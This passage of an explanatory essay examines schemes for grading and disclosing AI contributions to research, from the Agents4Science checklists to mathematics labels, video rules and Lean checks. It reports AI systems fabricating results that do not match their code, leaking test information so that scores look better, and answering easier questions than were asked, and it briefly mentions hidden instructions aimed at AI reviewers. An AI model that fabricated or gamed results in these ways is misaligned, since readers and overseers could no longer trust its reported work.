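The middle bands are wide. An AI that did 55% of the analysis gets the same letter as one that did 90%.

The conference's public database, *Paper Submissions*, also combines the letters into an autonomy score out of 12, which implies that an A gets no points and a D gets three. A paper whose hypothesis came entirely from an AI can therefore get the same score as one for which an AI did only the writing.

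### How the conference chose its papers

The conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers, based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then considered both sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers.

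AI reviewers alone therefore eliminated 174 papers. They were not very consistent. Gemini's scores averaged 4.23 and GPT-5's averaged 2.30. On the papers that a human also scored, GPT-5 differed from the human by 0.91 points on average and Gemini by 2.73, on a scale with a five-point range. Bianchi and colleagues quote a review in which Gemini called a paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the paper reported only the favourable results.

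### Whether human involvement helped

The bands allow a comparison between all the complete submissions and the accepted papers.

| | Submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| D at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| C or D at every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% |

Bianchi and colleagues infer from the first row that higher-quality work tended to involve humans more, but the numbers are too small to support that with any confidence. A share of 14.9% fits seven papers out of 47, so one accepted paper was probably missing from the count. If acceptance were unrelated to the bands, we would expect about 11 papers instead of seven. Picking 47 papers at random from the 253 would give seven or fewer about 9% of the time, and a gap at least this large in either direction about 18% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant only when the second figure is below 5%.

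The second row hardly changes. Any shift among the accepted papers was mostly from research done almost entirely by AI to research done mostly by AI, not towards research led by humans.

Even a real difference could have other causes. People who leave everything to an AI may also be less selective about what they submit. And since AI reviewers made most of the rejections, acceptance partly reflects which papers they rate highly.

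Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) report in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* that the conference rejected all three papers submitted from their largely autonomous system. The reviewers found the papers technically sound but criticised their small improvements, limited novelty, thin comparisons and shallow theory. The developers thought that more original ideas and a proper choice of comparisons would probably have needed human intervention. This is a more specific reason to think human involvement helps than the percentages provide, though it comes from one system.

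Humans had more input into hypotheses and experimental design, while the AI had more autonomy in the later stages of analysis and writing. The tutoring paper follows the same pattern.

Some authors complained that their AI lacked creativity, but one of the three best papers began with an AI's suggestion. Silvia Terragni, an engineer at the freelancing company Upwork, told ChatGPT about the kinds of problems her company deals with and asked it for paper ideas. One of its ideas became the prize-winning study of job marketplaces, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* (2025).

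### The LECTOR checklist

*LECTOR* (Zhao, 2025) includes a completed checklist, although it is not among the 48 papers on the conference's list. LECTOR is a method for scheduling vocabulary revision. It uses a language model to find words with confusingly similar meanings and accounts for that confusion in scheduling each word's next review. The experiment tested it on 100 simulated learners over 100 simulated days.

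| Stage | Band | What the humans did, according to the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | C | Gave the initial direction and some existing papers |
| Design and implementation | D | Checked whether the AI had strayed from the research objectives |
| Analysis | D | Reviewed and verified the results |
| Writing | D | Fixed formatting and tasks the AI had failed at repeatedly |

The paper's byline lists only Zhao. According to a footnote, the preprint server's policy did not allow the main contributor, an AI agent system called IntelliKernelAI, to be first author. The byline therefore gives almost the opposite impression from the checklist.

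The explanations are more useful than the letters. They show that humans chose the general direction and that the AI did the literature analysis and identified the problem. But they don't show who thought of using a language model to detect confusing words, which is the paper's main idea. They also don't show what the human review of the analysis consisted of.

That review missed a mistake in Zhao's abstract, which gives LECTOR a success rate of 90.2%, against 88.4% for the best existing method. The paper's own results include another existing method, FSRS, at 89.6%, so LECTOR's lead over the best alternative is 0.6 percentage points, not 1.8. The text also calls the improvement statistically significant, but the paper has no error bars or confidence intervals, according to the conference's other checklist, which covers research methods. Both mistakes are visible without running any code.

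### The tutoring paper in four bands

Ana and Ben would find the hypothesis stage fairly easy to grade. If Ana proposed the two hypotheses that the AI didn't, two-thirds of the hypotheses came from a human, which is band B. Her question also supports band B.

Design and implementation is harder to grade because it combines different kinds of work. Ana gathered the data on 400 pupils, which probably took longer than everything else combined and could justify a B. The AI wrote nearly all the code, which would be a D. The choice of regression could belong to this stage or to analysis. Analysis is probably a C, since the AI did most of it but Ben found an error and he and Ana edited the interpretation.

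For writing, they could defend any of the four letters, because the checklist doesn't specify which total the percentage is based on. The AI drafted 6,000 words, of which 3,600 survive. The last two rows below use invented figures.

| What Ana and Ben count | AI's share | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the first draft | 100% | D |
| Words in the final paper, if it has 4,500 | 80% | C |
| Words in the final paper, if it has 8,000 | 45% | B |
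| Decisions about what to say, if the AI made 8 of the 20 that stand | 40% | B |
| Working time, if the AI took ten minutes and the editing took 20 hours | Under 1% | A |

Authors could honestly report any of the five rows. For the same work, the paper's total autonomy score would range from 4 to 9 out of 12, depending on how they counted the writing and the design.

Each measure also has a defect. Counting drafted words gives the AI credit for text that Ana and Ben threw away. Counting surviving words lowers the AI's share if Ana adds a long appendix. Counting time makes a faster AI look like a smaller contributor. Counting decisions comes closest to what readers want to know, but someone has to define a single decision, and choosing the main claim matters more than choosing where to put a figure. This problem is more acute in mathematics, where a proof can depend on a single step.

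Human selection is especially hard to express as a percentage. For *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025), another paper with an Agents4Science checklist, AI agents developed the topic, the theory and the hypotheses, and the human acted as a "mentor" who approved or rejected the AI's ideas. The human's share is zero if one counts ideas proposed, but large if one counts decisions about which ideas to pursue. Miyai and colleagues say that humans only verified their system's outputs, but in their evaluation one of the researchers chose the best of six papers for each of three starting points. The AI wrote every word of those three papers, but the researcher's choices excluded the other 15 from further evaluation.

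The stages also overlap. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes how one of the accepted papers came about. An AI system was testing whether inconsistent answers from a chatbot reveal an attempt to get round its safety rules. The test failed, so the system investigated why. It found that well-trained chatbots refuse in such similar words that their answers look consistent and therefore safe. This became the paper's main finding. It was both a result of the analysis and the final paper's hypothesis, so counting it under only one stage would be arbitrary.

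*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, a survey of computer scientists, describes human involvement by initiative and supervision instead of percentages. Involvement is high if the author provides most of the contribution and initiative and closely checks what the AI does. It is low if the AI provides most of both and the author checks only loosely. These definitions are easier to apply than a percentage, but they leave out a common case in which the AI does most of the work and a person checks it thoroughly. Xexéo's separate facets for control and evaluation would cover that case.

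### What the authors' own grades can show

Authors assigned their own letter grades. Bianchi and colleagues describe automated checks for invented references and for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers, which two papers contained, but they describe no check on the grades.

Authors submitting to Agents4Science had a reason to overstate the AI's role, unlike authors at an ordinary journal, who have a reason to understate it. A paper done mainly by humans was ineligible, so some of the papers with a D at every stage may have had more human help than their authors reported. The trial can't show how the same people would have graded the same work for a journal where their own contribution mattered.

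Agents4Science does show that authors will complete such a form. Of the 315 submissions, 253 were complete, with letters and explanations that the conference made public. However, few authors had much to lose by being frank, since everyone there had used an AI extensively and said so.

Readers could learn much less about contributions from the first-author position than from the checklist. An AI was first author of every paper, including the roughly 45% of accepted papers with at least one stage in band A or B, where humans contributed half or more. The bylines therefore distinguished between kinds of contribution no better than bylines that list no AI. Only the checklist graded contributions, and it would have worked equally well below a human byline.

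Nearly two-thirds of the submissions were about AI and machine learning, where an agent can often do a whole study on a computer. The results are therefore a poor guide to research that involves schools, patients or laboratory experiments.

### Human co-authors as checkers

The AI was the first author, but humans still had to do much of what journals expect of an author. Human co-authors presented the 14 highlighted papers, and Bianchi and colleagues argue that they need to check references carefully. The conference's software searched the web for every reference and flagged those it couldn't find. Only 111 of the 253 submissions (about 44%) had no flagged references. A flagged reference isn't necessarily invented, since a real but obscure report may be hard to find. A real reference can also be irrelevant to the sentence that cites it, a problem Miyai and colleagues often found in their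 system's papers.

Another of the best papers, on a San Francisco policy that lowered towing fees for people on low incomes, gives an example of a useful human check. The AI kept giving the wrong start date for the policy, which could have spoiled the results because the study compared what happened before and after that date. Min Min Fong, one of the paper's human authors, found the error by checking the original source. She told Science News that "the core scientific work still remains human-driven". Her comment is strange for a paper with an AI first author, and it suggests that she and the conference had different ideas of what the main contribution was.

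Other checks failed or never took place. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used an AI agent to compare all 27 accepted Agents4Science papers with available code, and 27 of the rejected ones, with their code. They found at least one fabrication in 16 of the accepted papers and 22 of the rejected ones. They counted as fabrication any mismatch between what a paper reports and what its code does or produces, whether or not anybody meant to deceive. For example, one submission reported a success rate of 85.5% that its code produced by adding random variation to a fixed value of 0.85.

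Human experts reviewed a sample of 144 of these findings and confirmed 142, so the method rarely raises false alarms. The conference's AI reviewers had missed more than 85% of the fabrications, mainly because they read the papers but not the code. The human co-authors had either missed them too or let them through.

Having a person on the byline evidently doesn't guarantee that someone checked the paper. Chen and colleagues found fabrications in only 10% of the papers they tested from FARS, a 2026 system that works without human feedback. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because FARS is newer and produces its papers uniformly. But it suggests that papers from better software were less likely to contain fabrications than papers with human co-authors.

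Comparing a paper with its code doesn't reveal every problem. Miyai and colleagues' system once worked on distinguishing familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. The test code supplied the two groups in separate batches, and the AI adjusted its scores using each batch's average, which revealed which group the batch contained. The code did what the paper described, and the results looked excellent. According to Miyai and colleagues, an expert in the field would notice the mistake immediately.

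Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist at Stanford who reviewed for the conference, found the papers she saw technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". The checklist does not cover whether a paper is interesting or important.

The trial's evidence about what AI can do is already out of date. *ScientistTwo* (2026) presents an autonomous research system whose papers got higher average scores from AI reviewers than papers accepted at ICLR 2026, a standard the Agents4Science papers fell short of. AI reviewers missed a great deal in 2025, so there is reason to treat these scores with some caution. If the systems are that much better, more papers will have a D at every stage, and the four letters will be less useful for telling papers apart.

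### Successors and imitators

The Agents4Science website still showed only the 2025 edition in August 2026. A separate group, from the Indian research lab Lossfunk and the university BITS Pilani, organised a similar online event for July 2026, the Conference for AI Scientists (CAISc 2026), which acknowledges Agents4Science as its inspiration. One of its organisers, Dhruv Trehan, was the human author of the accepted paper on chatbot refusals. Its programme included a panel, *AI Across The Scientific Method*, with Federico Bianchi of Agents4Science.

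The new conference, CAISc 2026, relaxed the first-author rule. Under its *Call For Papers*, a paper qualifies if its primary author is an AI or if an AI substantially supported a significant portion of the work. The organisers kept a checklist on AI involvement, which covers the models, their roles and their level of autonomy. They also required authors to specify where and how humans had intervened. That requirement is an improvement for a paper like LECTOR, whose readers need to know what the human verification involved.

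Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a detailed checklist like theirs, but no journal is known to have done so, or to have copied the first-author rule. A newer checklist for research with AI agents, *ACORN* (2026), was initially inspired by a different reporting standard for language models. It records the agent's contributions by CRediT role instead of by four broad stages, so the tutoring regression would have its own entry under formal analysis. The agent can draft the checklist, but the human authors remain responsible for both the research and the completed form.

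## How mathematicians grade and report the AI's part in a proof

An AI can now supply an entire proof, and mathematicians have started to design their own ways of reporting what it did. Scales based on the amount of AI contribution are hard to apply in mathematics, since a single lemma (a smaller result that the main proof relies on) can matter more than the fifty pages around it. A computer can also check every step of an argument, which makes it less obvious what a human author is still responsible for.

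### Separate scales for autonomy and importance

Aletheia is a research system that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model. One part writes a proof, another checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the system reaches a limit on attempts. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe Aletheia's first results and propose a way to label them. They worry that exaggeration is easy because only a few experts can judge a typical new result. AI companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate, and mathematicians now have one too, because a result attracts more publicity if they play up the AI's contribution.

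The labels, which take after the levels for self-driving cars, combine a letter and a number. The letter grades autonomy:

- H (primarily human) means that people produced the core mathematics. Any help from the AI was minor, such as a literature search or a routine proof that the authors could have written.
- C (collaboration) means that people and the AI both contributed something essential.
- A (essentially autonomous) means that the AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

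The number indicates the importance of the result, regardless of how it was produced. Level 0 is for results suited to a student competition or a PhD exercise, and level 1 is for new results too minor for a research paper. Level 2 covers anything publishable in a respectable journal. Level 3 is for major advances of the kind published in the five leading general journals, and level 4 is for landmarks such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Feng and colleagues classified their own results as follows.

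| Importance | H: primarily human | C: collaboration | A: essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Negligible novelty | | | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1. Minor novelty | | | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2. Publishable research | Complexity bounds; arithmetic volumes | Generalised Erdős problem 1051; independence polynomials | Eigenweights |
| 3. Major advance | | | |
| 4. Landmark breakthrough | | | |

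The Erdős problems are questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and tracked in an online database. An AI solved or partly solved four of them by itself. The zeros and the 1 in their grades reflect that most of the solutions turned out to be quite elementary, although the problems had been open for decades. The paper's text also gives an A0 to a fifth, problem 935, which the table omits. Its solution turned out to be in the literature already.

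The number does little more than separate trivial results from real ones. Feng and colleagues made level 2 wide enough to include nearly everything professional mathematicians publish, because they didn't want to rank human work. An A2 could therefore be a very minor paper or an influential one.

The two empty rows were empty as of February 2026. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, lists later results. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points in the plane, a result many mathematicians consider worthy of a top journal. In November, L. Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude, which is surely a level 4 result. "Working with" suggests a C, but assigning the letter requires knowing who supplied the main ideas.

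The letter is harder to apply than it looks. One of the papers with an H concerns algorithms for making decisions when the odds are uncertain. The paper depends on a numerical bound, and Aletheia found a better one than any found by the mathematicians or other AI systems that had tried. Feng and colleagues justify the H by saying that the AI's part was small and that the human authors could have supplied it. Whether they could have is the test of non-redundancy that philosophers apply to claims for credit. The AI arguably passes it, because the humans had a bound that was good enough for their purpose but had not found this one.

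Feng and colleagues would also give an H to a paper whose authors got their key idea from talking to an AI that made no mathematical contribution, even if the research might not have happened otherwise. Under a purely counterfactual test, the AI would get credit.

The A grade does not account for the human work of selecting from the AI's output. Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems and returned 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians could definitely mark 200 of these as right or wrong, and they found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, and only four of those gave a new solution to all or part of a problem. Feng and colleagues describe the human role in these results as correcting minor inaccuracies. That is a fair description of the human work on the proofs themselves, but people also had to identify the four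 new solutions among the 212 candidates.

### Who signed the eigenweights paper

The only paper graded A2 in the table is about eigenweights, constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry. Tony Feng and two other mathematicians had calculated some but did not know how to determine them all. Aletheia did so without human intervention, using techniques from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians.

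*Eigenweights for arithmetic Hirzebruch Proportionality* (2026) has one author, Feng, who states in the abstract that the paper documents the work of a custom AI agent. Feng and colleagues add that the AI generated all the mathematical content, while a human wrote the final version from its output.

Everyone who wrote the Aletheia papers agreed that only people should be authors, even when an AI contributes enough that it "would traditionally merit co-authorship", and they cite this principle to explain the byline. Their reason is the usual one, that an AI can't be held accountable for the work. They add that authors also answer for whether a paper credits earlier work adequately and accurately, which a computer check of the proof can't guarantee.

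The abstract contains much of the information that a byline normally would. In mathematics, a single name above a theorem usually means that this person proved it, but here it means that Feng posed the questions, wrote up the answers and vouches for them. This arrangement is close to the "Research-Discovery Report" that Ryan proposed. But a database that lists only titles and names would not show who did what.

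### Interaction cards

Feng and colleagues also publish a "human–AI interaction card" for three of the papers. Each card summarises in a few lines what the people asked for and what the AI returned, and links to the raw prompts and outputs. The eigenweights card records only three requests, one for each of three families of algebraic structures called groups, and a fully correct solution to each.

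According to the card for the paper on independence polynomials, two mathematicians asked Gemini Deep Think for an inequality and received a complete proof. They then asked Aletheia for a harder extension, and it returned an outline with the crucial ideas and several key lemmas. The mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler proofs of their own. In the extension, the AI supplied the strategy and the humans filled in the steps, the reverse of what people often expect. Both this paper and the generalised Erdős problem get a C, and only the cards show how the collaborations differed.

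For any result graded C or A, Feng and colleagues suggest that authors publish at least the prompts and outputs that contain the AI's essential new ideas. This is more practical than publishing the full records that GAIDeT's developers objected to, because most prompts contain no essential idea.

A card can make a collaboration look tidier than it was. The card for the generalised Erdős problem has five entries, but Feng and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the exchange was too messy to replicate exactly. The card on independence polynomials names Gemini 3 Deep Think for the first proof, while the main text names Gemini 2.5. The cards also omit failures. The eigenweights paper grew out of a wider effort to test AI systems on research problems, and the systems made no autonomous progress on most of them. A reader who saw only the card might conclude that AI systems generally answer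 such questions correctly.

### Four stages graded separately

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, a paper on information theory (the mathematics of communication and data compression), Chao Tian and Krishna Narayanan grade more aspects of the work than DeepMind does, but not its importance. They divide research into four stages: formulating the problem, solving it, verifying the solution and explaining it. Verification has two scales, one for reasoning and one for computation.

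| Stage | Levels |
|---|---|
| Formulation | F-0: humans posed the problem. F-1: the AI refined it in a way that changed the direction of the research. F-2: the AI found the question and gave a substantive account of why it was new and mattered. |
| Solution | S-0: direct prompting. S-1: a sustained exchange between people and the AI. S-2: an automated process, such as a program that repeatedly generates and tests candidates, or a team of AI agents. |
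| Verification of reasoning | A-0: no complete check. A-1: the authors or their collaborators checked it. A-2: an independent expert checked it. A-3: a proof assistant checked it. |
| Verification of computation | N-0: the proof doesn't depend on any. N-1: ordinary numerical evidence. N-2: a rigorous certificate, such as an exact calculation. N-3: a certificate that somebody independently reran or that a proof assistant covers. |
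| Exposition | T-0: the AI wrote the final text with little human input. T-1: the authors revised an AI draft. T-2: humans led the writing or substantially reorganised it. |

The letters mean different things in DeepMind's scheme, where an A2 is a publishable result that an AI produced essentially alone. Here, an A-2 means that an outside expert has checked the reasoning.

Verification needs two scales because many computer-assisted proofs combine an argument with a computation. Suppose someone argues that a claim about infinitely many codes must be true if it holds for 500 particular ones, and a computer then confirms all 500. Even a correct calculation proves nothing about the other codes if the argument that led to the 500 is wrong. Tian and Narayanan say that a proof is only as sound as its weakest indispensable part, so N-2 can't make up for A-0.

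### One paper through all four stages

A binary deletion channel is a communication line that loses some of the zeros and ones sent through it without indicating where. Its capacity is the highest rate at which anyone can send information through it reliably, and no one knows a simple formula for it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos used AI agents to produce upper and lower bounds that determine the capacity to within a hundredth of a bit.

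**Formulation: F-0.** Papailiopoulos posed the question.

The solution is graded S-2. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable developed the arguments, designed and ran numerical checks, and reviewed one another's proofs, while Papailiopoulos steered the work.

**Verification: A-0 and N-2.** The files published with the paper include code that rigorously checks the calculations. But Papailiopoulos has said that he did not fully understand the proof, and only other agents had audited the reasoning. Tian and Narayanan therefore infer that nobody had completely checked the reasoning that connects the calculations to the channel's capacity, and they call the result provisional.

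**Exposition: T-0.** Agents drafted and revised the manuscript under his direction.

In another of their cases, Y. Wu answered a question about entropy, a measure of uncertainty, with a proof that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered under interactive guidance. Wu then simplified the proof, made it self-contained and wrote the paper, so the paper gets F-0, S-1, A-1, N-0 and T-2. In both cases a person posed the question and an AI found the proof. A scale that recorded only the AI's contribution to the discovery might give the two papers the same grade, but a reader has much more reason to rely on Wu's.

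The scheme also shows how little detail many disclosures give. Of the 24 entries in Tian and Narayanan's comparison, 11 have no grade for the solution stage and nine have none for verification of the reasoning, because the public accounts didn't support one. Braverman and He's paper on the undirected multiple-unicast conjecture, for instance, credits ChatGPT with the counterexample and states that the authors checked the proof, but it doesn't make clear whether the exchange was a single prompt or a long conversation.

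The scheme transfers fairly well to the tutoring paper. Ana's own hypotheses would be F-0, and the AI's might be F-1 if it changed what the study set out to test. The text would be T-1, since Ana and Ben cut and corrected an AI draft. Ben's rerun of the code belongs on the scale for computation. On the scale for reasoning, the paper would get only A-0 unless Ana or Ben had also worked out whether the regression answers the question. CRediT and GAIDeT would both show that someone checked the work, but not what they checked.

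### Why the scheme has no percentages

Tian and Narayanan consider a percentage split between human and machine unnecessary and extremely difficult. One of their reasons is that the split depends on what one counts, which is also the problem with the four bands at Agents4Science.

They also argue that contributions can depend on one another. Suppose that a mathematician reduces a theorem to a single inequality, an AI proves the inequality, and the mathematician deduces the theorem from it. The AI would have had no inequality to prove without the reduction, and the theorem needs both steps, so a figure such as 50–50 would not measure anything.

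This objection is stronger than the first because no choice of unit would resolve it, whereas a journal could resolve the first by specifying what to count, such as surviving words.

### Keeping origin apart from checking

If an AI supplies a key lemma and the authors check it, the paper can reach A-1, but the lemma is still the AI's. Tian and Narayanan insist on reporting both facts. Authors might otherwise feel that spending a week checking every line of an argument had made it their own. That checking deserves credit and lets readers rely on the proof, but it doesn't change where the argument came from.

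Because of this separation, Tian and Narayanan also do not accept the common disclosure that authors take full responsibility for a paper as evidence that anyone checked it. Taking responsibility is a promise to answer for a proof in the future, while A-1 concerns what somebody has already done. A paper by Y. Shmalo on threshold functions, which appear in simple models of decision-making, gets no grade for reasoning because Shmalo directed the agents and accepted responsibility but did not document a complete human check. By contrast, Vincent Tan states in two papers that he independently verified every mathematical statement and proof in the final version.

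Some mathematicians now report the AI's part in a proof lemma by lemma. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), a paper on a two-dimensional model from physics, names the seven lemmas and propositions that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol helped to prove. Readers who distrust those systems therefore know which results to check, such as Lemma 5.26. The disclosure is less clear about whether anyone reviewed the lemmas before publication. It says that "they" were generated one at a time and carefully reviewed, but the preceding sentence is about typing formulas, so "they" may not include the lemmas.

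The same disclosure says that AI did not generate any of the new ideas, but that conversations with ChatGPT about existing tools were extremely helpful while the authors developed the main ideas. Both statements can be true. Under DeepMind's rule about inspiration, the paper would be graded H.

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure of AI use, and urges academics to treat it as part of the research rather than an extra chore. His essay begins with a fairly exact disclosure that he wrote all the text himself and used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, help with the bibliography, and remind him of words when he could only define them.

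Tian and Narayanan say they want to describe the research process, not divide the credit for it. Feng and colleagues name a human as the sole author of a paper they grade as autonomous. Neither scheme sets a threshold for authorship, so a journal that wanted to admit AI authors would still have to decide which grades were enough.

### Whether credit will move away from discovery

Tian and Narayanan expect the grades to affect credit in another way. They suggest that as AI systems produce more new results, mathematicians may care less about who discovered a theorem first and give more credit for posing problems, checking proofs, and interpreting and explaining results.

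Some evidence supports this. All 24 entries in their comparison are F-0, so people were still choosing the questions. Explaining an AI's result has also become a publishable contribution. According to Liu, nine mathematicians wrote a paper that verified and explained OpenAI's result on distances in the plane, and Terence Tao explained a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Alpöge had found with Claude. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as computer code, reportedly about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. Anyone who explains that proof clearly enough for a graduate student to follow will deserve a good deal of credit.

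AI systems are also used for work beyond discovery. Liu helped develop OSVerify, a checking agent that found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Tian and Narayanan expect that an author may soon also direct an AI through the exposition and get a perfectly clear text. The row of F-0s is also less reassuring than it looks, because many of the problems were well-known conjectures that others had posed years earlier. Someone who solves one with an AI gets no credit for formulating it. Tian and Narayanan add that authors whose AI came up with the question might not want to say so.

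Mathematicians still care about priority, even though credit for a discovery has become harder to prove. The paper on the two-dimensional model notes that its main ideas were in place by February 2026, before the latest AI breakthroughs, and lists three dated talks as evidence.

Liu reports that when OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their unpublished work. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, also led to a dispute over credit. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names OpenAI as the author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts under its own name with no human authors.

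Listing a company on the byline is an odd compromise. It avoids naming an AI, and a company can at least issue corrections and face legal action. But it hides which people and systems did the work, which a graded model is supposed to show.

### The Yang–Mills proof and earlier work

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI gave an AI-generated proof of this to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians.

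Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that the committee accepted the proof but found that it did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. They cite this as one of two shortcomings that justify holding such material back for a short, fixed period, so that a group like theirs could release a proof together with an account of what it does and does not establish. For every proof they review, they plan to judge whether it gives fair credit, as well as whether it is correct.

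Neither grading scheme would have revealed the problem. DeepMind's autonomy scale compares the AI with the people working on the same paper, so an AI can earn an A for a proof that depends heavily on what others had published. "Autonomous" means that nobody helped during the project, which readers could easily mistake for originality. Tian and Narayanan deliberately exclude from their scheme the question of who originated every earlier idea, because it is not specific to AI. They are right that people also fail to cite their predecessors, but a mathematician usually knows where an idea came from, while an AI may not be able to say.

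Aletheia solved four Erdős problems that turned out to have solutions in the literature already. Feng and colleagues searched the logs of its reasoning and concluded that it had not copied those solutions directly, but they couldn't rule out that it had absorbed them in training. They call this "subconscious plagiarism". Mathematicians therefore need to search the literature before they grade an AI's contribution, or they may give it credit for a solution that somebody else found first.

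### An author on video

STOC 2027, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, requires a video of an author explaining each submission. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee (2026) says it requires this because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

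The rule doesn't grade the AI's contribution. An author whose AI found the whole proof has to make the same video as one who used no AI. The committee wants to see whether the author can answer for the proof, and it is sensible to test that directly. Papailiopoulos might have found it hard to make such a video about the deletion channel, but Wu probably would not have.

A recorded talk is a fairly weak test, though. An author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and nobody interrupts to ask why a lemma needs a particular assumption. Questioning authors without an AI at hand, as Mirończuk suggests, would reveal more but take far more of the reviewers' time. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, whereas the two previous editions drew about 800. The video also needs only one author, so a co-author who understands none of the work can still be listed.

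### What a machine check leaves to people

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. Its small core, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. If the kernel accepts a proof, no human has to vouch for every line, which would be impossible for a proof of 17 million lines.

A Lean proof weakens one argument for human accountability. Editors want somebody to answer for a paper partly because readers can't check it for themselves. With a Lean proof, readers can rerun the check, so they don't need to know whether the author is honest, careful or human. Experts already behave this way to some extent. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, whose author had proved a weaker version of a theorem in 2016, presumes that OpenAI's proof of the stronger version is correct, partly because there is supposedly a Lean formalisation.

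The kernel doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the one announced in the paper. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its Yang–Mills claim was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory, so a valid proof of it would not have proved the announced result. The committee had to formulate stronger tests, which the submission then passed. In their second statement, of 3 November, Douglas and colleagues describe comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, which requires people who know the subject.

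AI systems tend to answer the easiest version of a question. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct solutions to Erdős problems, 50 answered questions that Erdős had not meant to ask. Those solutions were in ordinary language, but Lean would have accepted correct formal versions of all 50.

A Lean check may also cover less than it seems to. About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning to use Lean. That code doesn't necessarily prove everything in the paper. The post explains that AI-generated code needs several tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on many of these papers. Lean itself has also had a bug that affected its ability to reject false proofs. Still, OpenAI later withdrew three of the papers without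 Lean code because of a sign error, which is a good reason to want the check despite its limits.

Two of OpenAI's manuscripts prove related results about noisy communication, and a reader could wrongly assume that the same Lean formalisation covers both. Tian and Narayanan give the first an A-3 because the formalisation covers it, but they give the second no grade for its reasoning because its main argument has not been covered.

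The human share can still be quite small. When Durcik, Fraccaroli and Roos proved a result related to that pair, they themselves wrote the paper and the formal statements of the theorems, and OpenAI's Codex generated the formal proofs under their supervision. A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so authors who can't follow every step of the proof may still be able to vouch for exactly what it proves. This arrangement is attractive for a graded model because the AI could get full credit for the formal proof, and readers would know which part depended on human judgement.

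People would still have to answer for the citations, the claim that the result is new, and anything in the text that goes beyond the formal theorem. Not all of them need to be authors. The Yang–Mills committee did some of this work from outside, much as referees do. OpenAI's first submission suggests that leaving this work until after the announcement is risky.

Proof assistants help most research less than they help mathematics. For the tutoring paper, Lean could confirm that a regression formula has the properties statisticians claim for it. It could not confirm that the AI included the right variables, or that a pupil who missed the final test should not count as scoring zero.
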